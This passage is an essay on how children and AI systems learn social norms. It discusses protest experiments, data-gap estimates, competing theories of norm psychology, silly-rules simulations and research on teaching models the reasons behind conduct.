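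These tests have no passing score, and a model doesn't need to match the children's rates of protest. A model would be more sensible than many three-year-olds if it never corrected people for departing from a newly invented action, since such corrections are arguably a mistake.

A model may still recognize the experiment, since descriptions of it have circulated since 2011. Using new objects doesn't solve this, because the published result is about the pattern across conditions. Replacing the puppet and the nursery with a workshop makes recognition less likely. Adding the stray remark and the private habit helps more, because the original study did not include them, so a model can't recall results for them.

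## Whether machines need the child's mechanisms

If a model failed the workshop test, it would be natural to conclude that it lacks something three-year-olds have. The argument is that children learn norms from little evidence because they can read intentions and readily expect rules, that systems without these mechanisms learn norms badly, and that developers should therefore build the mechanisms in or train them.

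Every step of this argument is open to doubt. Children have years of relevant experience before they meet the puppet, and psychologists disagree about whether any part of the mind is specialized for norms. Some AI systems learn unfamiliar norms fairly well without a component designed to do so, and simulated agents that expect rules infer many that don't exist.

### How much evidence a child has had

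A three-year-old who corrects a puppet may have seen the "right" action only once, but she has been listening to people for three years. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) compares how much language people and models receive. The figures for models are in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
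| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion tokens |
| Another company's model, according to a leak | 3.6 trillion tokens |

At the same rates, a three-year-old has heard between 4 and 36 million words. Other estimates fall within Frank's range. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* estimates that a child hears about 10 million tokens in the first two years. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* says that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn a language. At Frank's highest rate, a person would hear about 1.1 trillion words in that time, close to the figure for Chinchilla.

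Frank offers three possible reasons for the gap: evolution has prepared children's minds, children connect words with what they see and touch, and much of what they hear is conversation they take part in. Only the first would be a reason to build something into models. The other two suggest that models need different experience.

Word counts also leave out correction and play. Everyday speech contains more about norms than explicit teaching does. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, notes that adults "leak" their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks about other people. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* tested how much a machine could learn from talk between caretakers and children aged one to six. Simple models trained only on these conversations judged the morality of new scenarios more accurately than chance,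 but less accurately than models trained on more text. A child's surroundings therefore contain usable moral information, though word statistics alone may not explain what a child does with it.

The protest experiments may also overstate how well children learn norms. In the studies with unfamiliar objects, the researchers had invented the action, so there was no real norm to discover, and a child who treated the action as a rule counted as having inferred one. In NormGym, the newcomer has to find the rule that the group enforces. A model that treated every deliberate action as a rule would look like a fast learner in the puppet experiment but might never finish its errands in NormGym.

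### Passing on what people do and finding out what is true

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik distinguish passing on what people already know or do from discovering what is true. They compare language models to writing and libraries, which are very good at transmission. Children also make discoveries by acting on the world and revising their ideas. For example, someone without a compass can draw a circle with a round-bottomed teapot, although a ruler is more closely associated with drawing. Children usually recognized this, but the language models of the time did so less reliably.

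What people accept and what is correct are harder to separate for conventions, because a convention is correct when people accept it. A model that accurately reproduces what Americans think about talking in cinemas has the right answer about American norms. But a visitor must find out whether a particular household has a tapping rule, perhaps by skipping the tap once to see what happens.

### Whether children have a psychology for norms

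The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich (2006) made an influential case for an inborn psychology of norms. In their model, as Heyes describes it, one innate mechanism detects signs of a norm in other people's behavior and infers its content. A second innate mechanism stores the norm, detects breaches, and motivates the person to comply and to punish those who don't. The norms themselves come from society.

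They point out that every known society has norms, that norms matter for survival and reproduction, and that children follow and enforce them early without being taught to punish. People also comply when they have nothing to gain, as when they tip in a restaurant they will never revisit. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich (2011) argue that once groups enforced local norms, people who learned them readily did better, so natural selection favored minds suited to learning norms.

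Michael Tomasello's explanation starts from shared intentionality, the ability to form goals and intentions with others. Young children first cooperate with a single partner, and each comes to expect the other to do their part. From about age three, they extend this sense of "we" to their group and treat its ways of doing things as binding on its members. On this view, a child enforces a rule as a member of the group that holds it.

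Heyes argues that Sripada and Stich's evidence does not require an inborn norm psychology. Societies that face similar problems may arrive at similar solutions without one. A skill's importance does not show that it is inborn, since reading is important but too recent for evolution to have given people a mechanism for it. An ability that develops early suggests an inborn mechanism only if children could not have learned it by then, and nobody has shown this. People can even learn to comply with a norm for its own sake. For example, a Victorian child who earned smiles by standing up as a courtesy to adults could come to enjoy standing up.

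Her strongest evidence against a dedicated mechanism is that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, adults saw invented hunting tools of various lengths and heard how good each was for hunting. The length they considered "normal" depended on both how common and how good the different lengths were. A mechanism dedicated to norms should presumably keep the two apart. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a well-designed norm learner would also use what is common as evidence of what people approve of.

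In Heyes's account, children begin with general-purpose learning that also occurs in other animals. They later learn ways of reasoning about rules from other people, much as they learn to read and write. She suggests that young children protest because they are unpleasantly surprised and because they have learned that words like "no" and "must" change what others do.

Surprise alone can't explain why children protested more when the adult had seemed to recognize the objects. Heyes can reply that adults have more often rewarded children for copying confident people. She proposes testing this by first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning explains protest, the children should then object when the puppet copies the adult. But children who understand norms might also object, because they could take the rewards as a sign that doing the opposite is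 the rule, so this result would not show which explanation is right.

Heyes defines normative behavior as complying, enforcing and commenting. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* raises the question of whether this makes fruit flies normative, since female flies copy one another's mate preferences and so create local traditions. The same difficulty arises with machines, because if compliance were enough, a robot that merely copied its neighbors would understand norms.

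The accounts have different implications for AI:

| Account | What the child contributes | What a machine might need |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn norm psychology | Mechanisms for finding, storing and enforcing norms | A built-in equivalent, or enough training to replace it |
| Shared intentionality | A sense of belonging to a "we" | Joint activities in which it has commitments to its partners |
| General learning and culture | General learning, plus ways of thinking learned from others | Feedback on its conduct, along with the talk about norms already in its training text |

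Even if the nativists are right about children, machines may not need the same innate mechanism, because training on trillions of words might provide some of what evolution gave children. And even if Heyes is right, a network that learns differently from a child might still benefit from built-in help.

Existing systems don't settle this question either. Claude Opus 5 did fairly well in NormGym without a special norm module, but nobody knows whether it developed something like the child's mechanisms during training. Systems with built-in help, such as the debate modules and Oldenburg and Tan's agents, learned some norms but also copied or inferred too much.

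### Practice with arbitrary norms

One proposal is to give machines practice with rules that have no practical benefit. Two sets of simulations suggest that such rules can help a group maintain its useful ones.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) begins with the Awá, a people of Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke the feathers, which seems to have no practical use, and avoid bright feathers. People mock the one man who makes his arrows differently. An AI system that inferred an arrow's purpose and left out everything else would make a working arrow but break the group's norms.

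Their simulations examine why groups might keep such rules. Each group starts with 100 agents, who meet in pairs. When someone could break an important rule, one member of the pair gains a point if the other would punish a breach and loses a point if not. With a silly rule, nothing is at stake, but the agents still learn whether their partner is a punisher. Staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers.

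Suppose an agent estimates that 60% of its group are punishers. If its confidence is equivalent to 50 past observations, meeting two non-punishers lowers the estimate only to 58%. If a shock has reduced that confidence to the equivalent of two observations, the same meetings lower the estimate to 30%, and the agent may leave a group worth staying in. Silly rules give agents more chances to observe who punishes, at little risk. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and showing a willingness to punish was a small burden, about 75% of the shocked groups still existed at the end of the simulation. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. But when agents were already confident, silly rules only added to the burden.

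In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), neural networks had to learn by trial and error to follow and enforce a rule against eating certain berries. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth four points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only one point per berry. Agents could also zap each other, in which case the target lost 35 points and the attacker normally lost 20. An agent that had eaten a forbidden berry appeared in a different color to the others, and an attacker who zapped it gained 15 points instead.

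The researchers compared groups with no forbidden berries, groups where only the poisonous berry was forbidden, and groups where a harmless berry was also forbidden. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when it was forbidden, and they spent even less time poisoned when the harmless berry was forbidden too. In the middle of training, groups with the extra taboo also earned more in total, despite the reward lost to punishing agents for eating harmless berries. This advantage was statistically significant in three of ten periods, or two after correction for multiple comparisons.

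Köster and colleagues' explanation is that chasing and zapping an offender, unlike learning what to avoid, works the same way for any taboo, so the silly rule gives agents more practice at enforcement. Better enforcement then makes it easier for everyone to learn what to avoid. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that the benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though the pattern was uneven.

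These results only weakly support training language models on arbitrary norms. The simulation marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so no agent had to work out what counted as an offense. The benefit also depended on a whole group learning to punish reliably, so a single newcomer in an office would gain little from it. NormGym's training exercises are closer to the proposal, but they produced only a small improvement in a small model.

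### Appropriateness as completing a pattern

A theory from Google DeepMind and several universities suggests that language models may already work in broadly the right way. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people decide what to do by implicitly asking what a person like them does in a situation like this, much as a language model continues a text.

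In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers a friend asking her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana instead. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would probably make her avoid them in many more situations. She doesn't need a memory like these to avoid eating the plate, because her general knowledge already makes that continuation very unlikely. Similarly, a model can follow a new rule stated in its prompt, and its training has already made many familiar norms automatic.

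The theory treats a sanction as information that makes an action a less likely continuation, both for the offender and for anyone who hears about it. This explains how gossip can teach a norm to people who have never been punished. In this theory, behavior is normative if a widely shared pattern of sanctions encourages it, so a rule within one household is only a narrow convention. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier version, discusses friends and family separately.

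The theory can't show that children lack special mechanisms, because it starts with adults who already have a culture and takes no position on how they acquired it. It also predicts that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing sanctions. That fits poorly with NormGym, where models learned less from other characters' red crosses than from their own, though the models' limited memory may be the reason. A newcomer that learns by completing patterns could copy a grandfather's poem along with the tap, unless it noticed that only leaving out the tap brought a sanction.

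### Teaching the reasons behind conduct

Developers can also teach a model why it should behave in a certain way. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic says in its current constitution, which describes how its model Claude should act, that clear rules are predictable but can't cover every situation, whereas judgment can adapt to new ones.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several kinds of training on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost never misbehaved in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

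One possible explanation is that reasons help to show how widely a rule applies, which examples leave open. A model that sees only approved answers may learn a narrow rule about similar cases. If it learns why the answers are good, it can apply those reasons to other kinds of cases.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes the related proposal that AI systems treat a rule as a stored conclusion about what the people affected would agree to. If circumstances change, the system can work out again what they would agree to. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer apply once the emergency is over.

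But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in an update on the interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, since some kinds of training can carry over well even if most don't. Still, Lindsey's observation is a good reason not to assume that success on one set of dilemmas will extend to every workplace or household.

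Reasons are also less useful for discovering arbitrary norms. A model that understands why guests should respect harmless customs may look for a rule about tapping and follow it, but it still has to learn from the family what the rule is.

### When expecting rules does harm

A machine that readily infers rules may also pick up bad or needless ones. Oldenburg and Tan's agents came to share norms even when they started with none, because they took patterns in each other's behavior as evidence of rules. In an office with several AI agents, an accidental habit could become a rule in the same way, and people might then follow it because the agents did.

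Machines can also perpetuate old norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of robots trained on children's stories, which may reflect outdated ideas about parenting. The problem would be worse if a model treated common practices as right, since its training text usually includes far more about an established practice than about a recent objection to it.

Enforcement adds a further risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether robots that enforce silly rules might change what the rules mean to people. They also warn that robots that ignore such rules could make it harder for people to tell whether their group still enforces anything. Societies differ in their norms about how to respond to a breach, which *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls metanorms. A robot that corrected people as freely as a three-year-old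 corrects a puppet would go against the practice of the BaYaka, who usually avoid singling anyone out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that AI systems learn to tell important rules from silly ones. When a system can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first, but a system that treats all rules as equally important may cut back on both kinds. For example, a robot carrying a child out of a burning house should not stop to follow a rule about tapping the doorframe.
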